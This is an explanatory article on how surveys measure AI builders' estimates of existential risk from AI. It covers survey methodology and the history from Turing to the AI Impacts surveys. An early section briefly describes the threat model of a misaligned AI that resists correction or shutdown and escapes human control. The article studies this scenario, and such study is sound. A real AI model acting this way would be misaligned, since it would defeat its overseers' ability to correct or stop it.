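# Public attitudes toward existential risk from AI, and why few AI builders used to worry about it

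## What does a survey about existential risk from AI measure?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI systems. Researchers have since surveyed the people who build AI about it, and pollsters have surveyed the general public. The results are hard to compare because "5%", "very concerned" and "a global priority" are answers to different questions, and even two percentages may refer to different outcomes.

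Much of the literature starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) calls a risk existential if it threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". A civilization that collapsed and never recovered would therefore qualify, even if people were still alive. His earlier *Existential Risks* (2002) separates endurable disasters, which people can recover from or cope with, from terminal ones, which annihilate or permanently cripple them. A pandemic that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. The word "premature" matters because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out some day whatever happens, if only because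 of the heat death of the universe.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found that believers and sceptics alike use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably, and proposed reserving "existential" mainly for extinction. The research group AI Impacts chose the wider sense for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (the "AI Impacts survey"), which it ran among authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that this choice has a drawback. Nobody can tell whether a respondent who gives 10% is thinking of human extinction or of people surviving with no say in what happens to them.

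The core argument that AI could bring this about starts with developers building a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. They must give it goals, but people are bad at writing down exactly what they want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then could not eat. Researchers have not solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Instrumental convergence is the thesis that systems with very different final goals would seek some of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. A system can get further with more money and more computers, and it cannot reach its goals if somebody switches it off or rewrites them. So if people notice that its goals are slightly wrong and try to correct them, the system has a reason to resist, and since it is more capable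 than they are, it may well succeed. Swoboda and colleagues set out much the same argument, and add that a system able to improve itself could pass human ability in a short time.

In one small experiment that illustrates how a goal can go wrong, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes this case, names three conditions for a loss of control: AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must be inclined to do so, and people must deploy them where they have the chance. Modest disagreements about each condition can produce a large disagreement about the probability of losing control. Someone who gives each condition a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, arrives at 12.5% for all three, while someone who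 gives each 20% arrives at 0.8%. A loss of control also need not end in extinction. The earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) draws a comparison with computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

AI could also cause an existential catastrophe without disobeying anyone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include cases where people passively cede it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) considers four possible causes: malicious use, competitive pressure among companies or states, failures inside organizations, and "rogue AI" that escapes control. A survey question about AI causing extinction covers a terrorist who used AI to engineer a virus, but a question about humans failing to control AI probably does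 not.

### Who counts as a builder

AI builders are the people in universities and companies who research or engineer AI systems, or lead their development. Academics are the easiest to survey because their papers list their names and email addresses. Company engineers may know more about the newest systems, but many publish little, and their employers may care what they say in public. The two groups overlap, since companies employ many researchers who publish.

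There are few executives, and the public learns their views mostly from interviews and signed statements. An executive who calls the company's own product dangerous may be sincere, but critics discussed by Swoboda and colleagues suspect that such talk makes the company look responsible and draws attention away from the harms it causes now. An anonymous questionnaire removes some of these incentives, but it also prevents researchers from asking respondents what they meant.

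A signature is a different kind of evidence from a survey answer. In 2023, several hundred AI researchers and developers, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Their signatures show that they were willing to endorse the sentence, but not how likely they thought extinction was. Nobody knows how many people read the statement and declined to sign.

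### Four kinds of question

Polls about existential risk from AI may ask people how probable it is, how concerned they are, how it ranks among their other worries, or whether they support a policy. Headline writers tend to treat these measures as interchangeable.

AI Impacts asks respondents for the probability that progress in AI will one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A person's estimate of the chance of such an outcome is informally called their p(doom). It is a degree of belief, since there are no past cases to count. Bostrom gives the example of an empty cave, which is still unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

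People often state a p(doom) without giving a date or saying what it is conditional on. Somebody who thinks superintelligence has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 20% chance of killing everyone if it does, can truthfully report either 20% or 10%. AI Impacts deals with this in one question by telling respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. It uses that term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

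Some also suspect that respondents write "5%" when they mean something tiny. Grace replies that a person who means one in a million, and feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1. This is a good reply, but it doesn't address respondents who type 5% to mean "I have no idea".

The question "How worried are you that AI could end human life: not at all, a little, fairly or very?" measures concern, which combines how likely an event is with how bad it would be. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats these separately. An unlikely but very severe event can be as worrying as a probable one, so a parent who puts the chance at 1% may sincerely answer "very". Grace, Stewart and colleagues had this problem in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), when they asked researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years.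 They noted that they could not tell whether a high answer meant that the researcher thought the scenario was likely, disastrous or both.

A ranking question might read: "Which of these worries you most about AI: job losses, false information, loss of privacy or human extinction?" The answers reflect salience, which is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks beside other issues. They don't measure how strong the worry is, since someone who fears extinction a good deal can still rank it last if the other issues worry them more, and someone who isn't very worried about any of them can rank it first.

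To measure support for a policy, a pollster could ask, "Should governments forbid companies to build superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe?" People may say yes because they fear for their jobs. Others may expect disaster and still say no because they think a rival country would go ahead anyway. Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with now. Their examples of such research included making algorithms easier for humans to interpret and, in one version, measuring bias. A respondent could want much more of that research without thinking about extinction.

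An engineer would not contradict herself if she put the chance of extinction at 5%, called herself very concerned, ranked extinction below false information, and opposed the ban.

### Median and mean

Suppose ten people answer a probability question with 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%. The median is the middle answer, or the point halfway between the two middle answers when the number of answers is even. Here the two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of answers, which is 164 divided by 10, or 16.4%.

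From the same ten answers, a journalist could report that the typical respondent sees a 5% chance of catastrophe, using the median, or that respondents put the risk at 16% on average, using the mean. The mean is higher because the two highest answers account for 120 of the 164 total points, and nobody can answer below 0% to offset them. If the highest answer had been 100% instead of 70%, the mean would have risen to 19.4% and the median would not have changed. A journalist could also count respondents, and would find that four in ten put the risk at 10% or more but only three in ten put it above 10%.

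Whether the median or the mean is better depends on how it will be used. The median is the middle person's answer, and a few joking or fanatical answers can't shift it much. But someone who had no idea which of the ten people to believe, and gave each the same weight, would have to put the risk at the mean, 16.4%. The median also doesn't show how much people disagree, since it would be the same if all ten had answered 5%.

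### Who answers, and in what words

A survey's results depend as much on its sampling frame, the list from which it draws people, as on the arithmetic. Grace and colleagues built the frame for their 2023 survey from people who had published at six AI venues in 2022, so an engineer who helped train a famous model but published nothing at those venues that year could not appear in it.

The response rate is the share of people invited to a survey who answer it. In 2023 AI Impacts received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses, a rate of 15%. Including the 1,607 addresses that failed would lower the rate to 14%.

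Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who don't. Suppose a survey invites 10 worried researchers and 90 unworried ones, and all 10 of the worried reply but only 10 of the others do. Half the answers will express worry, although only 10% of the people invited are worried. The low response rate, 20% in this example, doesn't cause the error by itself. If 20% of each group had replied, the answers would have come from 2 worried researchers and 18 unworried ones, which matches the true share of 10%.

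Survey designers try to keep people's opinions about the topic from affecting whether they reply. In the invitation to its 2023 survey, AI Impacts described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", offered $50, and later sent reminders. It also looked up demographic details of many people who had not replied, to compare them with those who had. Researchers can use such checks to find out whether women or graduates from Asia are underrepresented, but not to learn directly what the 85% who didn't reply think about extinction.

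A wording effect is a change in answers caused by the phrasing of the question. People who have just read that the chance of dying by lightning is 1 in 300,000, and who must answer in the form "1 in X", will probably give a lower probability than people who fill in a blank percentage. Researchers can sometimes detect a wording effect by asking one random group how likely AI is to cause human extinction, and another how likely extinction is because humans fail to control AI. The second outcome is one form of the first, so it cannot be more probable. If the second group still gives clearly higher figures, the phrasing is probably the cause.

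Reports of a survey's results can also leave out the question's original wording. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a standing panel of AI experts, at first gave one result as the probability that a scenario would come true. The panelists had estimated what share of the panel would later say that the scenario best matched the world. The institute restored the original wording after a reader's criticism.

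Finally, surveys differ in whether their questions are closed or open-ended. A closed question has a fixed set of answers. Kauk, who put the AI Impacts question to language models instead of people, also had each model pick exactly one of the four causes of catastrophe, so no model could name a fifth. Respondents answer an open-ended question, such as "What, if anything, worries you about AI?", in their own words, and researchers then sort the answers into categories. A list of answers can remind people of dangers they would not have brought up themselves, so open-ended questions are a better guide to what comes to mind unprompted. But they rely more on the judgement of the researchers, who must decide whether "losing control" belongs with extinction, privacy or jobs. Content analysis, the systematic counting of topics, themes or tones in a body of texts such as news articles, requires the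 same judgement, because "AI threat" in a headline may refer to an AI that kills everyone or to a forged email from a bank.

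## How much did AI builders worry about this before 2016?

Turing, Wiener and Good published their warnings between 1951 and 1965, and each attached conditions that people tend to leave out when quoting them. Turing's warning assumed that machines could learn to think. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Turing (1951) predicted that such machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments, credits this talk with the idea that machine takeover would quickly follow machine intelligence. In another talk that year, quoted by Wilks (2019) in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought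 people would still feel "greatly humbled". According to *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), he called the prospect remote, though "not astronomically remote", and expected it within the next millennium if it came at all.

The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried more about how fast machines worked than about how clever they would become. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. People might be able to understand everything such a machine did, but not in time. An owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum output may be bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned strategy from war games with badly chosen rules might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. Wiener concluded that if people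 use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, was mostly hopeful. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, reasoned that a capable enough machine could design a better one, which would set off an "explosion". He thought the result might be a Utopia or "the extermination of the human race", and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, guessed that this would happen in 1978 and wanted a single machine under United Nations control, to prevent conflict between rival machines.

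Good's best-known account of the intelligence explosion, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". It later calls this machine the last invention that people need ever make. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that writers usually cut the sentence there. The rest of the sentence requires the machine to be "docile enough" to tell people how to control it, so Good did not assume that they would work this out for themselves. A friend told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the explosion, and in a 1998 autobiographical note Good wrote that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction".

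None of the three gave a probability, and Wiener was not an AI researcher. Anyone in the field who read *Science* or listened to the radio could have learned of the idea from them.

### What the field did with the warnings

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program of the kind Wiener used as his example, answered him within months. His reply, also in *Science*, was subtitled *A Refutation* (1960). Samuel argued that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Wiener had already attacked this view in his article, though he attributed it to "the man in the street" and not to researchers. Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, later wrote in *Nature* that Samuel's own program had helped to discredit the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in", because it had learned to play far better than Samuel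 did.

Michie also organized what seems to have been the field's first meeting on the subject. In June 1972 ten men, nearly all of them AI researchers, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como. Powell (2023) reconstructed the meeting from archives in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*. Michie gave the participants Good's 1965 paper to read. They listed as dangers a loss of control through inability to understand complex systems, the use of AI by "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. They then signed a conclusion postponing any action until machine intelligence had developed further. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought it "too early to speculate". Powell calls this sort of claim disingenuous, since the group speculated freely for days, and she suspects that threats to research funding played a part.

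Still, McCarthy's position had some merit. He also held that methods for controlling AI would have to depend on a better understanding of intelligence, and in 1972 nobody had a system on which to test such methods. That was a reason to return to the question later, but the field did not. Michie tried to arrange another conference in 1974, 1975 and 1976, and failed each time for lack of money and participants.

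Histories of the subject often miss a poll from the same year. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported the answers of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. One question was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered it called the risk "negligible", most of the rest called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming".

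That is a surprisingly high level of concern for 1972, but it is easy to overstate. Michie did not report how he found the 67 respondents or how many of them skipped the question, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that his article contains little on method. A takeover need not mean extinction, and respondents may have meant different probabilities by "substantial", some perhaps as low as 2%. Most also expected machine intelligence to enrich human culture. Still, the answers suggest that the idea of a takeover had occurred to at least some people in the field.

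There is little worry to report from the next three decades. Funding rose and fell with expectations. A critical British government review by the mathematician James Lighthill led to cuts in the 1970s, and a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, collapsed at the end of the 1980s. Researchers turned to narrower problems. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel write in *How Long Until Human-Level AI?* that by the time of a 2009 conference, human-level AI took up "only a fraction of the field's efforts". The machine-learning researcher David Krueger writes in *Facing AI extinction* that by 2012 most of his colleagues had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig did raise the question, in a short discussion called "What if we do succeed?" at the end of their textbook, which first appeared in the mid-1990s and became the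 standard one.

### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy, a computer scientist who did not work on AI, wrote the warning that reached the largest audience in these years. Joy was co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, and he published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in the magazine *Wired* in April 2000. He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology differ from earlier dangerous technologies because their products could copy themselves, and because small groups could use them without rare materials or large factories. He expected computers to be powerful enough for human-level machines by about 2030. He proposed that people stop pursuing some kinds of knowledge, which he called relinquishment.

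The essay drew a lot of comment, much of it about Joy's proposed remedy. John Seely Brown, chief scientist at Xerox, and the historian Paul Duguid replied that Joy had considered technologies in isolation from the institutions, markets and laws that shape them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had first alarmed Joy, accepted that the dangers were real but thought that broad relinquishment would require a totalitarian state and would drive the work underground. Neither reply shows that self-copying robots would be safe. Because Joy had tied the risk from AI to two other technologies and to a ban on research, a scientist could reject the ban without considering the risk from AI.

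After that, organized attention came mostly from outside university AI departments. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. Its staff came to define its purpose as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*).

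### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, president of the field's main scientific society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of long-term AI futures. He chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Dietterich and Oren Etzioni. The panel met in person at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. Its members chose the place partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA.

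*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reports that the panelists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. They agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted work on a better definition of "intelligence explosion". The group on these long-term questions also suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

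These recommendations are hard to reconcile. If experts still need to define an intelligence explosion before they can study how likely it is, it seems early to tell the public that it is unlikely. Horvitz and Selman did not report a probability or a vote, so we can't tell how many of the 25 dissented. Their summary gives no argument for the scepticism except that progress had been graceful and, to many in the field, disappointingly slow. The panel is good evidence of what prominent researchers thought in 2009, but much weaker evidence that they were right.

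Selman recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, that its members had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. He also recalled that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed too alarmist.

### The first polls

At about this time pollsters began to ask experts for probabilities, mostly about when human-level AI would arrive. Such forecasts were scarce, and questions about harm were rarer still. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* counts only eleven predictions from before 1980 in a large collection, besides Michie's poll.

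Baum and the two Goertzels surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, a 2009 conference in Washington on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, their median estimates gave AI a 10% chance of passing a Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents also estimated the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AI to pass the test came from an open-source project, the US military or a profit-seeking company, and their answers varied widely. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reported that four experts put this chance below 20% whoever built the machine, while four put it above 60%.

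The survey had only 21 respondents, so four people make up 19% of the sample, and the numbers can't support strong conclusions. Selection is a bigger problem, because people don't usually travel to a conference on human-level AI if they think it impossible, and Ben Goertzel had helped to found the conference series. The survey shows that some people who were trying to build human-level AI thought it could well turn out badly, but it doesn't show how many ordinary AI researchers agreed with them.

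In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed a wider range of people for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned four groups: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, which Müller had organized; participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI, one of them devoted to its impacts and risks; members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence; and the 100 most cited authors in AI. They asked about machines able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower bar than the high-level machine intelligence of the AI Impacts survey. According to AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll*, the overall response rate was 31% and the median date for a 50% chance of such machines was 2040.

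Müller and Bostrom also asked respondents to assume that these machines would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average, respondents gave 18% to "extremely bad", defined in the questionnaire as existential catastrophe, and 13% to "on balance bad". The figure of about one in three is the sum of these two.

The average hides a large difference between the groups:

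| Group | Response rate | Average probability of "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 65% | 24% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29% | 8% |
| Greek association | 10% | 6% |

The AGI participants gave the most alarming answers and had the highest response rate, supplying 72 of the 170 responses. Weighting each group by the number of people invited would have lowered the overall figure. The poll's best indication of what AI builders at large thought is probably the most cited authors' average of 8% for existential catastrophe, though it comes from only 29 people. Those were some of the most successful researchers in the field, and their average is hard to reconcile with the "overall comfort of scientists" that the AAAI panel wanted to explain to the public. Perhaps the comfortable ones did not reply. A few very high answers could also have raised the mean.

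### The turn of 2014 to 2016

Selman's slides describe a "change in sentiment among a good fraction of AI researchers" within about five years of the panel. He attributed the change mainly to machine perception. After more than fifty years of trying, researchers had systems that were beginning to see and hear, thanks to neural networks that many in the field had given up on. Large companies were also paying for the work. If he is right, laboratory results did more to change researchers' minds than any argument about superintelligence, since Good had published the argument decades earlier.

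Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did state the argument more fully, though. That year the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a warning about AI with Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook. Horvitz also started a study of AI's effects that is meant to run for a century. *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces the study to the AAAI panel.

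In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had co-founded, published an open letter on robust and beneficial AI. The signatories called for more research to make sure that increasingly capable AI systems "do what we want them to do". Thousands of people signed, including many leading AI researchers, and the entrepreneur Elon Musk gave $10 million for such research.

The letter does not mention extinction, though journalists often treated it as a warning of doom. It refers to great benefits and to avoiding "potential pitfalls", and a separate list of research topics ranged from unemployment and autonomous weapons to the control of superintelligent machines. Someone who cared only about self-driving cars could sign it sincerely. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, signed it, and he has been among the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatens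 humanity's existence. The letter did make the subject more respectable, because a young researcher could now point to a document signed by the field's leaders that treated the control of advanced AI as a research problem.

### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, a member of the AAAI panel who by then directed the Allen Institute for AI, thought that the alarm went beyond what experts believed. In March 2016 he had a question sent to 193 distinguished researchers who were Fellows of AAAI, and 80 answered. The question was when they thought "we" would achieve superintelligence, and it quoted Bostrom's definition of the term. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September as *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*.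 He combined the last two groups and concluded that 92.5% of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Etzioni's complaint about the opposing evidence was fair. Only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents came from the list of most cited authors, and many of the others had attended conferences likely to attract believers. Etzioni's own sample was more distinguished, and its response rate was higher, at 41%.

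But Etzioni had asked the Fellows when they expected superintelligence, not whether they thought it was a threat. A Fellow who was certain that it would arrive in 2050 and kill everyone would have chosen "more than 25 years" and counted towards his 92.5%. One who expected it in 2035 and thought it would cure most diseases would have chosen "10 to 25 years" and counted against that figure. Only "never" rules out worry about superintelligence, and 20 people chose it. The other 60, three quarters of the sample, expected superintelligence to arrive some day, and their answers don't show what they thought it would do.

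The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell made this objection in the same magazine that November, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom's case does not depend on superintelligence being near. Russell was one of the 80 and had chosen "more than 25 years" himself. Müller and Bostrom's results also support the objection. Their respondents' median date for human-level machines, 2040, was more than 25 years away at the time of the survey, yet the respondents put the probability of bad outcomes at nearly a third.

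When researchers expect superintelligence affects how urgent they consider the problem. Someone who expects it in three hundred years can reasonably leave the problem to people who will know more about it. Some of the comments Etzioni printed were of this sort, including one from a Fellow who thought it would most likely take centuries. Another Fellow called Bostrom a professional scaremonger, which is a much clearer sign of that person's level of concern than any date. But the answer "more than 25 years" covers both thirty years and three hundred, and anyone who thinks alignment may take decades to solve would treat those two very differently. If Etzioni had asked the same 193 people Müller and Bostrom's question about outcomes, he would have had the best evidence of the day. AI Impacts ran the first of its surveys that year, with a larger sample and a question about outcomes.

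The record suggests that a few prominent people gave early warnings, that the field organized very little in response before 2008, and that hardly anyone measured opinion before about 2010. It does not establish that builders were unworried, because for most of the period nobody asked them. When Michie polled them in 1972, about half of those who answered did not call the risk negligible.

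## What probability do AI researchers give to human extinction from AI?

In the most recent large survey of AI researchers, the median probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. The median in the previous survey, from October 2023, was 5%. AI Impacts collected the newer answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, describes the results in detail.

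SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% from 1,489 answers. That count combines three versions of the question, but the median and mean come from the most general version, which only some of the 1,489 people saw. When AI Impacts pooled all three versions, the mean was 18.2%, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, and 26% gave at least 25%.

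The question behind all these figures covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so the surveys don't show what probability researchers give to extinction alone. Katja Grace suspects that literal extinction is a small part of what respondents have in mind. Some of them mentioned other outcomes in their written comments, and in her experience AI researchers tend to express more concern about other issues. The probability they give to everyone dying could therefore be well below 10%.

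### How the survey works

AI Impacts looks for the email addresses of everyone who published in a given year at any of five conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the journal JMLR. For the 2024 survey, it wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023. It first announces the survey, then sends the vague invitation and offer of payment described earlier, followed by reminders. It also tests the questions on people who say aloud what they think each one means.

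Software randomly selects which questions each respondent sees, and most questions go to between 5% and 50% of the sample. This lets AI Impacts ask more questions without making the survey longer for each person. It also tests how wording affects answers, because the groups who see different versions differ only by chance.

The three versions of the extinction question all start with "What probability do you put on" and all refer to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the following ways:

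- The general question asks about "future AI advances causing" this outcome, with no deadline.
- The control question asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it.
- The hundred-year question is the general question with "within the next 100 years" added.

In 2023 about half the respondents were asked the general question, and about a quarter were asked each of the others. Respondents were also asked, in Müller and Bostrom's format, to divide 100% among five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

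According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), almost all of that year's questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. But AI Impacts invited authors from more venues in 2023 than in the earlier years, when it invited them from only two.

| Survey | Venues | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 355 to the outcome question | about 20% |
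| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | about 17% |
| 2023 | all six | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | all six | 2,052, of which AI Impacts analysed 1,580 | 10% |

The next table gives the median answer to each question. It also gives the mean, in brackets, for the two years in which answers to the general question can be compared. A dash marks a result missing from the press reports of the 2024 survey.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
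|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome question, "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% | – |
| General question | not asked | 5% | 5% (16.2%) | 10% (18.3%) |
| Control question | not asked | 10% | 10% | – |
| Hundred-year question | not asked | not asked | 5% | – |

The 2023 mean of 16.2% comes from the 1,321 people who answered the general question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes this figure with the question's full wording.

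### Is the rise from 5% to 10% real?

Both medians come from the general question, asked in the same words of researchers who had published at the same six venues. But the response rate fell from 15% to 10%, and in 2024 AI Impacts dropped 472 responses from people it had invited by mistake. It's hard to know whether either difference raised or lowered the answers.

Even if the samples match perfectly, the mean rose by only about two percentage points, so it would be misleading to say that researchers are twice as worried. The median can jump further because people like round numbers, and presumably few answer 7% or 8%. In the journal version of the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The share must have been below half for the general question, since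 its median was 5%. In 2024 the share across the three versions was 51%. When the sample is so evenly split, a fairly small number of people moving from 5% to 10% is enough to double the median. With 1,489 answers, the margin of error on the 2024 share is about two and a half percentage points either way.

The wording of the question affects the answer as much as the year does. In 2022 and 2023, the median answer to the control question was twice as high as the median answer to the general one, although the control question is narrower. AI Impacts uses answers to its narrower questions to set a minimum for the broad one. If the median respondent gives 5% for the next hundred years, the chance over all time must be at least 5%. This reasoning is sound, but applying it to the control question would have put the general risk at 10% or more in 2022. Taken together, the surveys suggest that the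 median researcher has put the risk at around 5% to 10% since at least 2022, and that this estimate probably rose a little in 2024.

Most respondents in 2023 gave some probability to both very good and very bad outcomes. Grace and colleagues found that 59% of net pessimists, who thought bad outcomes more likely than good ones, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 34% of respondents said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI progressed faster than it does now, 34% preferred slower progress and 29% the current speed. Respondents agreed much more about safety research, which 72% wanted society to prioritize more.

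The 2024 respondents also rated how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. "Substantial" or "extreme" concern was the choice of 83% for AI making false information such as deepfakes easier to spread, 77% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and only 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Someone could give a 10% chance of extinction at some point in the future and still think deepfakes deserve more concern over the next thirty years, since people are already making them.

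### Did enough people answer?

Of all the people who answered anything in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 97% answered one type of question that mentions extinction and 95% answered the other. Critics of the survey have sometimes claimed that only a handful of people answered these questions, but they seem to have misread the random assignment. For example, only about a quarter of respondents answered the hundred-year question because AI Impacts showed it only to them.

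A more worrying problem is that most of the people AI Impacts wrote to did not respond. A reader who commented on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and that they would probably have answered differently from those who did.

AI Impacts replies that 15% is a normal response rate for a survey of this size. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but its results implied a rate of only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A later University College London survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. These comparisons show that AI Impacts ran its survey competently, but a survey with a typical response rate can still be as biased as most surveys. It would be more helpful to know why people did or didn't answer.

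### Did concerned people answer more often?

Grace accepts that researchers who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part. A few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But there aren't many of them. In 2023, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This was the top answer, which AI Impacts explained as having a particular interest in the subject.

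Her best evidence is that the median for extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5% among respondents who had thought about the subject "very little" or "a little". "Very little" could mean that they couldn't remember ever thinking about it, and "a little" that it had come up in conversation a few times. People who have hardly thought about a risk are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to raise the alarm about it. So even if safety researchers were heavily overrepresented, they didn't produce the 5% median.

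But the same finding makes the 5% less credible as expert opinion. Someone who can't remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines may know a lot about image recognition, but has no special insight into whether AI will kill everyone. The figure doesn't depend on uninformed respondents, though, because those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers, not the much lower ones that would have been more reassuring.

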